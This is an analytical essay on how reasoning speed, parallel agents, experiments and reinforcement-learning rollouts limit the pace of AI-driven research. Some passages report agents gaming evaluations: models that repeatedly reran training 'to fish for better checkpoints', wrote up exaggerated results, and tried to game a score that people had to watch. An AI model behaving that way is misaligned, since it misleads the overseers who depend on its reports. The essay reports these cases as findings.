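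On ordinary benchmarks the gap is smaller, but long chains usually still do better than parallel attempts that use the same number of tokens. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites a 2025 experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, in which longer chains beat majority voting on four sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to olympiads. It also cites Muennighoff and colleagues, who saw accuracy on graduate-level science questions level off with voting but keep rising with longer chains until the chains filled the model's context.

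Comparisons at equal token counts suit a lab that is short of chips, but they understate the value of parallel attempts to a lab that is short of time, because the model generates most of the tokens in those attempts simultaneously. In the programming experiment's sequential method, the model wrote a solution, then checked and revised it for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel method, it wrote several solutions and chose one using the same kind of check. The waits below assume 100 tokens per second.

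| Method | Tokens per problem | Approximate wait | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 10 minutes | 34% |
| Parallel attempts | 160,000 | 12 minutes | 45% |
| One thread with revisions | 160,000 | up to 27 minutes | 49% |
| One thread, up to 16 rounds | 500,000 | up to 83 minutes | 55% |
| 16 threads, up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | up to 80 minutes | 61% |

At 160,000 tokens, revising scored four points higher than parallel attempts but could take more than twice as long. Running 16 threads of revisions scored six points higher than one thread could, and took almost no extra time. The 16 threads wrote 7.6 million tokens, which would have taken a single stream 21 hours.

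The results also suggest that a better checker could replace most of the sequential work. A slightly different version of the model, which averaged about 65,000 tokens per attempt, solved 73% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. With a perfect checker, a lab could have had those solutions after about 11 minutes, while the full system solved 61% of the problems in 80 minutes. The 256 attempts would have used about 17 million tokens per problem, a little over twice as many as the full system.

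The tradeoff also applies to images. In *UniT* (2026), four rounds of revising an image matched the best of ten images generated independently. Generating all ten at once takes about as long as generating one, so the parallel method uses 2.5 times as much computation as revision but takes about a quarter of the time.

Some evidence suggests that a model's shorter reasoning chains are more often correct. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers by the same model to the same question. Choosing the answer with the shortest chain improved accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over choosing at random, while choosing the longest reduced accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the benchmarks. The shortest chains were 25% to 50% shorter than a random one. A lab could therefore start several attempts in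 parallel and take the first to finish, which would save time and probably improve the answer.

This doesn't contradict the maze experiment. A long chain is often a sign that the model took a wrong turn, as in the expensive runs that Bai and colleagues saw. Cutting every chain short wouldn't fix the wrong turns, and the maze models did much worse when they ran out of tokens before finding a path.

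### Splitting a chain into threads

In parallel sampling, every attempt works through the whole problem. A model can instead divide the problem into subtasks and work on them in parallel. It writes a short outline of the subtasks, the software starts a separate thread for each, and the model reads the results and continues once all the threads have finished. The wait then depends on the longest thread instead of the total number of tokens.

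Suppose a fraction f of the chain divides evenly among m threads, and the rest has to stay in sequence. The speedup is then

S = 1 / (1 − f + f/m)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the 1960s. Even with infinitely many threads, the speed only doubles if half the chain can be divided, and increases tenfold if 90% can.

*ThreadWeaver* (2025) trained a model to split its reasoning on mathematics problems into parallel threads. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the longest sequence of tokens fell from an average of 15,100 to 13,200, so the model finished about 1.14 times as fast. The best speedup in the paper's main comparison was 1.53. The 2025 AIME problems had longer chains of reasoning than the Minerva Math problems but sped up less, because many Minerva problems contain separate calculations or checks. By Amdahl's law, an average speedup of 1.14 means the model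 divided about a quarter of its reasoning if it used two threads at a time, and about an eighth if it used very many.

These gains are small, but that might be due more to the model's training, which started from examples of ordinary sequential reasoning, than to how the problems have to be solved. Someone who had only seen people follow the coin one rearrangement at a time might not think of combining the rearrangements in pairs either.

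AI companies also sell modes that use more computation for parallel reasoning. Google's Deep Think, released in August 2025, explores several ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering. A version of it had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but Google said it took hours on hard problems. The faster version released to customers reached only the bronze level, so parallel reasoning evidently hadn't removed the need for long reasoning.

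### Teams of agents

Threads share one model's context and usually last for minutes. In an agent team, each member has its own context and tools and may work for hours. Typically a lead agent divides the task, other agents work on the parts, and the lead agent combines their reports.

Splitting a task among agents can save a lot of time when the parts are independent. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research assistant in which a lead agent usually started three to five others to search for information. On Anthropic's internal test, the team scored 90% higher than a single agent, and searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic warned that most programming tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel than research did.

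In December 2025, researchers at Google and MIT compared single agents with several kinds of teams on different tasks. Teams with a lead agent did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where members could look at different figures separately. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each action changed what was possible next. Messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could have spent on the plan.

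Sometimes a lab can turn a sequential task into a parallel one. Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The work went well while the copies had hundreds of separate tests to fix. Then they tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was effectively one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with an existing compiler and only a random selection with the new one, so that each copy had different bugs to fix. But this required a working compiler to compare with, and researchers building something new often have no working version to use in this way.

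Coordination takes time too, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a task needs W tokens of work that divides perfectly among m agents, and the lead agent writes c tokens of instructions for each of them before they all start. The longest sequence of tokens is then

n = W/m + cm

which is smallest when m = √(W/c). With ten million tokens of work and 1,000 tokens of instructions per agent, the best team has 100 agents. The lead agent writes 100,000 tokens of instructions, and then each agent writes 100,000 tokens of its own. At 100 tokens per second, the team finishes in 33 minutes, compared with 28 hours for a single agent, so 100 agents are 50 times as fast as one. Doubling the team to 200 would make it slower.

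A hierarchy is faster. If every manager instructs ten agents, instructions pass through three levels to reach 1,000 workers, which takes 30,000 tokens in sequence. Each worker then writes 10,000 tokens, and the team finishes in under seven minutes. Real teams also lose time to summaries, misunderstandings and duplicated work, and few tasks divide into 1,000 equal parts. Takeoff models represent how such losses grow with the number of researchers by a single number, the parallelization exponent.

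Hard problems don't always need large teams of agents or very long chains of reasoning. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and in October 2026 released full or partial solutions to 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, based on OpenAI's figure of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Split among 10,000 agents, that would be at most 2,000 tokens each, so the paper rules out swarms of that size. A single stream at 54 tokens per second would take between 5 hours and 4.3 days to write 1 to 20 million tokens. If the work took three hours from start to finish, the model must have written an average of 2 to 34 streams at once.

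Serial depth did not prevent the model from solving these problems within days. But the model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems, and the others may need longer chains of reasoning.

### A project with ten dependent steps

Suppose a project has ten steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. Each attempt at a step takes a million tokens, or 2 hours and 47 minutes at 100 tokens per second, and succeeds 20% of the time. The lab can tell immediately whether an attempt has worked. A single AI researcher needs an average of five attempts per step, or 50 for the whole project. With more researchers, the lab can run many attempts at the current step in parallel and use a successful one to start the next step.

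| Parallel attempts at each step | Expected time for the project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 139 hours |
| 5 | 41 hours |
| 20 | 28.1 hours |
| 1,000 | 27.8 hours |

The first 20 researchers make the project almost five times as fast. Adding another 980 saves about 20 minutes, because with 20, almost every step already succeeds in the first round.

The researchers have to share their results after every step. If each worked through the whole project alone, with one attempt at each step, each would have a 0.2^10 chance of getting all ten right, or about one in ten million. The lab would need 29 million researchers for a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. The steps here are like the junctions in the maze problem. Sharing results also makes the project depend on the checker. If the checker accepts a wrong result at 5% of the steps, the chance that all ten results are right is only 60%, and the lab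 might not discover an error at step 2 until step 9.

Dividing the work within each step can reduce the 28 hours further. If half the work in every step can be split among many threads, the project takes about 14 hours, though still in ten stages.

The lab can also start later steps early by guessing how earlier ones will turn out, much as a draft model guesses tokens ahead. If each step has only two possible outcomes, two teams can work on step 2 (one for each outcome of step 1), four teams can work on step 3, and so on. With 1,023 teams of 20 researchers, all ten steps could run at once and finish in under three hours. Sometimes only one outcome is worth preparing for. In a proof, for example, a mathematician still has to find the right ten lemmas sequentially, but ten teams can then prove them at the same time, each assuming that the earlier lemmas are true.

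If each step could turn out in a thousand different ways, covering every possibility would take about 10^27 teams, so the lab would have to wait for each result before starting the next step. Ten undivided steps would take almost 28 hours at 100 tokens per second and less than four hours at 750, no matter how many chips the lab used.

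## Where the hours go when AI systems do research

The project in that example had no experiments to wait for, so all 28 hours were spent writing tokens. Machine-learning researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, and the training takes just as long however fast the researcher thinks.

### How long AI research takes

METR's time horizons don't show how long AI systems take to do research, because they measure how long the tasks take people. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, but it might spend twenty minutes or two days on them. According to a summary of a talk on AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker made this distinction and added that agents that succeed tend to do so relatively early in a run. Measuring longer horizons is also getting harder, since timing people on a month-long task takes at least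 a month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

An older METR test, *RE-Bench* (2024), did give people and models the same amount of time. It has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster, and 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but gained little from the extra hours.

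OpenAI found a similar crossover with *PaperBench* (2025), in which models and people with machine-learning PhDs tried to reproduce published papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Both tests used models from 2024, and current models can keep working for much longer. But a single number for how much faster AI is can mislead, because the agents were far ahead at two hours and behind at 32.

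In April 2026 Anthropic reported a longer run, on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Methods were scored by how much of the gap between the two models they closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, so the agents used about seven times as many hours but took two fewer days. The agents probably passed 23% long before the fifth day, though. People still gave each copy a different starting direction, because the copies otherwise drifted toward the same ideas, and had to watch for attempts to game the score.

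Later work at Anthropic compared AI agents with human researchers more on quality than on speed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test from October 2026 that limited experiments to 3,000 GPU-hours per model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text. The test compared their methods with one that humans had developed, from a recent paper neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved only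 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

An allowance of 3,000 GPU-hours lasts 15.6 days if the agent uses eight GPUs at a time, and just under two days if it uses 64. A model writing 60 tokens per second also needs just under two days to write ten million tokens. An agent that wrote that much would spend most of the project waiting for experiments if it used eight GPUs, but about half of it reasoning if it used 64. The more compute a lab has for experiments, the more the model's reasoning speed matters, as long as the experiments can run in parallel.

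Comparisons with human time can also overstate the speedup when the human time includes work the AI system didn't do. In February 2025, Google's AI co-scientist took two days to propose how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had taken about ten years to reach the same explanation, including the laboratory work that showed it was right. These times suggest a speedup of about 1,800, but the AI system only proposed the explanation, along with several others. It also had access to one of the team's earlier papers, which contained an important clue.

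Mathematics has no laboratory work or training runs, so thinking takes up nearly all the time. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google worked within the contestants' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions, and each solved five of the six problems. The open problems that OpenAI's model solved in 2026 each took about three hours of computing.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released in November 2026 was much longer, at 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. The Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten tokens per line, a single stream writing 60 tokens per second would need 33 days to write it. Either many streams wrote at once, or the writing took over a month, or ordinary programs generated part of the text. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized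 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms a version with only 76,000 lines, which one stream could write in three and a half hours. Writing out a good proof evidently takes little time compared with finding it. Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

### Thinking, tools and waiting

Studies of agent latency give very different ratios of writing time to waiting time (n/s and w in the formula for the thinking-speed multiple), mainly because their agents use different tools.

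*OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The agents often took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, and calls to the model took up 75% to 94% of that time. Clicking a button is almost instant, but the model reasons before and after every click. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had more history to process.

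Programming agents spend more of their time waiting than writing. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 software tasks and found that running tools and starting up the agent's working environment took 56% to 74% of the time, leaving 26% to 44% for the model. A large program can take minutes to compile and test after an edit of a few lines. *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (2025) looked at several kinds of agents and found that tools took up to 90.6% of the time. By contrast, writing seems to have taken about 88% of the time on the legal, financial and engineering tasks that Cerebras used to test its hardware.

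AI research also involves waiting for training runs. A small example is autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model improved, and starts again. If the agent writes 6,000 tokens between runs at 60 tokens per second, the writing takes 100 seconds and the agent completes nine experiments an hour. If it wrote 14 times as fast, it would complete 11.7. Even if the writing took no time, the five-minute runs would limit it to 12.

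The share of time an agent spends thinking stays the same if its tokens and its experiment time grow by the same factor. An agent that writes 1.2 million tokens between training runs of 16 hours and 40 minutes also spends a quarter of its time thinking. The share depends on how many tokens the agent writes for each hour of experiments, and a lab can change that ratio deliberately. It can let agents think for longer before they start an expensive run, or have them try ideas on models so small that a run takes seconds.

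Waiting for experiments may not be what limits today's agents, though. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which had agents take projects from an idea to a finished paper, concludes that compute was not the bottleneck. Owen and Bye's agents also had compute to spare. When they stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

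That behavior adds to the time people spend on review. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results, so Owen and Bye had to check each claim against the records. Nobody seems to have published what share of an AI research project's hours such checks take. The closest measurement comes from METR's early 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers, who spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting what the AI had written. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

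The amount of human work has fallen since then, at least by the companies' own accounts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, and OpenAI's Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes people as still setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. These decisions may be few, but agents can wait a long time for them. If an agent finishes at seven in the evening and the researcher reads the result at nine the next morning, a five-minute decision has delayed the project by 14 hours.

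### Amdahl's law

Suppose that thinking takes a fraction f of a project's time, and a lab makes it s times as fast while the rest stays the same. The whole project then becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. This is the law that limited the gains from parallel threads in the previous section, with faster thinking in place of more threads.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 5 times as fast | Thinking 14 times as fast | Instant thinking |
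|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 12.4 | 100 |

Making thinking instant would only double the pace of research if thinking takes half the time, but could raise it tenfold if thinking takes 90%. The measurements in *AgentCgroup* imply that instant thinking would make programming agents only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, while those in *OSWorld-Human* imply that computer-use agents would become 4 to 17 times as fast.

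Each increase in thinking speed also makes the next one less valuable. If thinking takes 90% of a project's time and becomes 14 times as fast, it then takes 39% of the new, shorter total. Making thinking 14 times as fast again speeds up the project by a further factor of 1.6.

The formula holds only if everything else stays the same, and in some ordinary situations it doesn't. One example is the project with ten dependent steps, with enough parallel attempts that each step takes 2 hours and 47 minutes at 100 tokens per second, if a person must also approve each result before the next step can start. The approval takes no time but can happen only between nine and five. If the project starts at nine on Monday, the third result arrives at 5:20 p.m. and waits until Tuesday morning. The same thing happens on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the last result arrives just before noon on Thursday, after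 75 hours. At 750 tokens per second, all ten steps are finished by a quarter to one on Monday. The model writes 7.5 times as fast, but the project takes about a twentieth of the time because no result has to wait overnight for approval.

People can also change what they do with their time. Kwa (2026), of METR, used a standard formula from economics to estimate what faster coding does for a researcher's total output:

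U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If σ is 0, it can't make up for it at all, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. (At σ = 1, the formula as written divides by zero, but its limit is U = g^β.) For a researcher who used to spend half the time coding, the choice of σ makes a large difference:

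| σ | Coding 10 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | no limit |

Kwa then estimated σ from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the rest of their work had been a strict bottleneck, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa thought that coding had probably become at most 23 times as fast and that contributors probably spent at least 17% of their time on it. If so, σ is at least 0.5. For any σ between 0.5 and 2, the formula gives a total gain of about 2.8 from an eightfold increase in code.

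However, a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than one in 2023. In METR's trial, developers produced somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they used AI. People also write programs with AI that they would never have written by hand, partly because it is fun. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagree.

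This is decent evidence that researchers can get around a bottleneck when one part of their work becomes much faster. But it concerns coding and the rest of a person's work. To get around slow experiments, researchers would have to replace experiments with thinking. The main dispute over Amdahl's law in AI forecasting is about how far they can do that.

### Newman's objection to AI 2027

The forecast behind *AI 2027* estimates how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed amount of compute, then divides by how much AI would speed up the work. The median estimate is 3.4 years of human work to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, another 19 years to reach a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to reach general superintelligence. The estimated speedups are 5x, 25x and 250x at the start of these three stages, and 2,000x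 by the end of the last.

Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, doubted that such large factors were possible. Besides designing and running experiments, people developing a model collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs, and test for safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. In an example from the discussion, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but is little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so AI research as a whole can become at most 100 times as fast.

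The effect of such a limit depends on its size. If each stage runs at its starting speed throughout, the three stages take 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 years, or just under two years in total. A limit of 100 times human speed raises the total to only 2.4 years. A limit of 10 times human speed, which applies if 10% of the work is still done at human speed, raises it to 12 years.

The forecast had already addressed this objection. It described an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up their implementation, which takes half of researchers' time. If the AI chooses much better experiments, progress can more than double, even though Amdahl's law seems to cap the speedup at 2, because the lab learns more from each experiment. Newman replied that overall progress isn't simply the product of how well experiments are chosen and how fast they are implemented, and that choosing experiments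 well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. The forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one at least as good as the best people at everything that would otherwise hold up the work, so there can't be ten activities left at which AI is little help. Another reply added that such a system would also work 30 times as fast as people. That would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000, even if the system were only as good as a person at the ten activities and extra copies were no use.

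That reply takes the speed for granted. If hard research requires such long chains of thought that the AI does the ten activities only three times as fast as people, the limit is 300. In the forecast's definition of a superhuman coder, the factor of 30 refers to how quickly the AI completes tasks, and the definition explicitly doesn't require it to write or think 30 times as fast. An AI whose reasoning takes too long to meet that standard hasn't reached the milestone, so in the forecast, slow reasoning would delay the speedup without changing its size.

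Newman accepted the correction about definitions and, in a follow-up, withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. The broader definitions also made the milestones harder to reach, so Newman considered raising the estimates of how long they would take. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of intuition. Newman also had doubts about how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and about whether a lab could achieve such speedups with a nearly fixed supply of compute, data and human experts. Nobody could judge the second question well without a full account of what goes into making a new model.

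A commenter on the follow-up imagined an AI company whose staff are mediocre and think a hundred times more slowly than normal people. The commenter argued that it would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI with the same compute, so a company whose staff think a hundred times faster should make much faster progress. Amdahl's law doesn't support that inference. If thinking takes 90% of the time, making it a hundred times slower slows the company down by a factor of 90, but making it a hundred times faster speeds the company up only by a factor of 9. The symmetry returns if σ is 1, because thought can then fully make up for a lack of experiments. The thought experiment therefore mostly restates the disagreement, although it does give some reason to doubt a very low limit, since it would be a coincidence if human researchers thought at just the speed beyond which more speed is nearly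 useless.

### Experiments that must run in sequence

Greenblatt agreed that compute could be an important bottleneck and said the debate should focus on it. He expected billions of copies of the best mathematicians, each running at 1,000 times human speed, to make progress in pure mathematics more than 1,000 times as fast. AI research differs because it needs experiments. He thought that much better judgment about which experiments to run, together with flawless implementation, might make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that the median employee of an AI company is perhaps ten times worse at using compute than the best one. An AI that was ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would be 100 times better, if the trend continues that far beyond the human range.

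A factor of 100 in usefulness isn't the same as a factor of 100 in time, because an experiment that depends on the result of another still has to wait for it. Suppose a project needs 20 training runs of 24 hours in sequence, with six hours of thought before each. It takes 25 days. There are several ways to shorten it:

| Change | Duration |
|---|---|
| None | 25 days |
| Thinking 14 times as fast | 20.4 days |
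| Instant thinking | 20 days |
| Half as many runs, six hours of thought each | 12.5 days |
| Runs of six hours on smaller models | 10 days |
| Half as many runs, six hours each, instant thinking | 2.5 days |

If the model writes 14 times as fast, the lab can save most of the six hours before each run, or it can keep the six hours and use them for 14 times as much reasoning. If the extra reasoning eliminates half of the runs, it saves far more time than finishing early would. In that case, faster reasoning helps mainly by improving the choice of experiments. It is uncertain whether the choice would improve that much, since longer reasoning has had steeply diminishing returns on other tasks.

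More chips can run several possible versions of the next experiment at once, but, as with the ten steps in the previous section, this works only if there are few possibilities.

One commenter compared relying on slow experiments to evolution, which takes millions of years because it has no faster method. People built aircraft much faster by ruling out methods that take a million years. A very fast AI might likewise run only experiments that finish quickly, such as training tiny models, and then apply what it learned in one or two large runs. Newman answered that methods developed on tiny models may improve some of a large model's abilities but not other important ones. A lab would find this out only from the large run, and more thinking can't shorten that run once it has started.

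Some evidence suggests that the choice of experiments already separates AI models that are good at research from those that are bad at it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several recent models a research task in which they could improve a measured result step by step. It found large differences in which experiments the models chose, how carefully they carried them out, and how they interpreted noisy results. None came up with a fundamentally new method. The differences make Greenblatt's argument more plausible, but they don't show how much better than the best human researchers an AI could be.

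### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave the first outside estimate of how much faster research at a leading lab had become. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

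The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of a benchmark index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used this index and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

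Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the public version, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful for judging how much time is spent thinking. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR still reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

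The estimate does not isolate thinking speed. By Amdahl's law, the same twofold speedup can result from different combinations of thinking's share of the time and how much faster it became. If thinking was 90% of the time, it only had to become 2.25 times as fast. If it was 60%, it had to become six times as fast, and if it was half, it had to become instant. This calculation also assumes that AI helps only by being fast. At Anthropic, AI lets one researcher hand work to many agents at once, and it may also produce better ideas or fewer mistakes.

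Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their labor is only one of the inputs to progress. She roughly estimated a factor of ten, close to the 12 that some Anthropic employees reported informally, and compared it to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. The comparison illustrates the size of the effect, which doesn't require any single model or person at Anthropic to think ten times as fast. The employees' self-reports are weak support for the estimate, since developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

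More experiments could also account for part of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) calculated in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that including such an increase would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's statement about training compute doesn't contradict this, because compute for experiments is separate from compute for the final training runs. But Tadepalli's result depends on how much Anthropic increased its compute for experiments.

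The serial speed of Anthropic's models rose only modestly in this period. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 40 tokens per second early in 2026, and Fable 5.1 wrote 62 in the autumn, or 1.55 times as many. If thinking took half of a project's time and the number of tokens stayed the same, this increase would make the project 1.2 times as fast. Unless Anthropic runs faster versions internally or the newer models need fewer tokens for the same work, most of the acceleration must have come from better models, more agents and more experiments.

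## Long chains also slow the training of the next model

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so most of the training run is spent writing tokens. Long chains of thought slow such a run, and faster chips can speed it up. The examples so far left out this effect and treated a training run as a wait that faster thinking can't shorten.

### One training step

Researchers call each complete attempt at a task a rollout. In the simplest kind of training, every step goes like this:

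1. Copies of the current model attempt a batch of tasks, usually several times each.
2. A test program, a proof checker or another model gives each rollout a score, the reward.
3. The training software compares the scores of different attempts at the same task, adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and sends the new weights to the copies.

The next batch can start only after that. *PEARL* (2026) describes an experiment in which an 8-billion-weight model learned to fix software. Generating the rollouts took 81.8% of the time, even though it used four times as many GPUs as the weight updates.

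The slowest rollout determines how long generation takes. In an example from a talk summarized on AI Engineer, a model wrote 1,280 answers to arithmetic problems. About 99% were finished within 40 seconds, but the last 1% took another 80, so for two thirds of the time the GPUs were working on about 13 answers. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest coding-agent rollout took over four times as long as the median. Adding GPUs barely helps with such stragglers, according to *Part II* (2025), which describes the training system ROLL Flash.

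Large batches make a long wait more likely. If 2% of rollouts take over an hour, a batch of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one.

### What day-long rollouts would cost

Suppose every update has to wait for rollouts from the latest version of the model. A run with U updates then takes

D = U × (n/s + w + u)

where n is the number of tokens in the slowest rollout, s is the serial speed, w is the time that rollout spends waiting for tools, and u is the time for scoring and updating. A rollout of ten million tokens takes 28 hours at 100 tokens per second, so 1,000 updates would take over three years even if w and u were zero. At 1,000 tokens per second, they would take just under four months.

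| Tokens in the slowest rollout | 1,000 updates at 100 tokens per second | 1,000 updates at 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 thousand | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| 1 million | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10 million | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 100 million | 32 years | 3.2 years |

Most published runs are near the top of the table. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a model practised software engineering in rollouts with a median length of 29,000 tokens and a cap of 131,000. Each training step took 22.4 minutes, so 1,000 steps would take about 16 days. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* put the usual rollout length in 2025 at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and said people hoped to reach 1 to 100 million.

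The number of updates varies just as much. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, improved a model with a trillion weights using only 108 batches of rollouts. With 28-hour rollouts, that would take about four months. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, trained a small model for 6,000 updates, which would take 19 years with rollouts of the same length.

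### Learning from slightly outdated attempts

The main remedy is asynchronous training, in which some GPUs keep generating rollouts while others update the weights. By the time a rollout is finished, the weights have been updated a few times, but the trainer still uses the rollout.

If a rollout can be up to d versions old, then d + 1 batches can be in progress at once, and updates can come up to d + 1 times as often. Hu and colleagues kept training stable with rollouts four versions old in their small model and eight versions old in a model with 30 billion weights. With a lag of eight versions, 1,000 updates with 28-hour rollouts would take about 129 days instead of more than three years. Extra chips do shorten training in this case, but the lab would need up to nine times as many for generation.

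However, they don't speed up the feedback, because the model still can't learn from the outcome of a 28-hour attempt until the attempt ends. A three-month period allows only about 78 such rounds in sequence, even if the lab updates the model 700 times.

While training its model Beam, the company Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The median rollout took 12 minutes and about 2% took over an hour, but in one step out of five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. If the trainer had waited for those rollouts, the waits alone would have added up to 50 days for every 1,000 steps. Instead, the system swapped in new weights while rollouts were still in progress, a method that *PipelineRL* (2025) also describes. A single rollout could therefore come from several versions of the model,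 and tokens were on average five versions old when the trainer used them.

*Part II* warns that training on old rollouts, which come from an earlier version of the model, can bias the updates and make performance collapse if the training method doesn't correct for it. *Seer* (2025) reports that many practitioners still preferred to wait for every rollout, and proposes speeding up the slow ones with speculative decoding. The technique suits this stage because the GPUs have spare capacity once most of the batch has finished.

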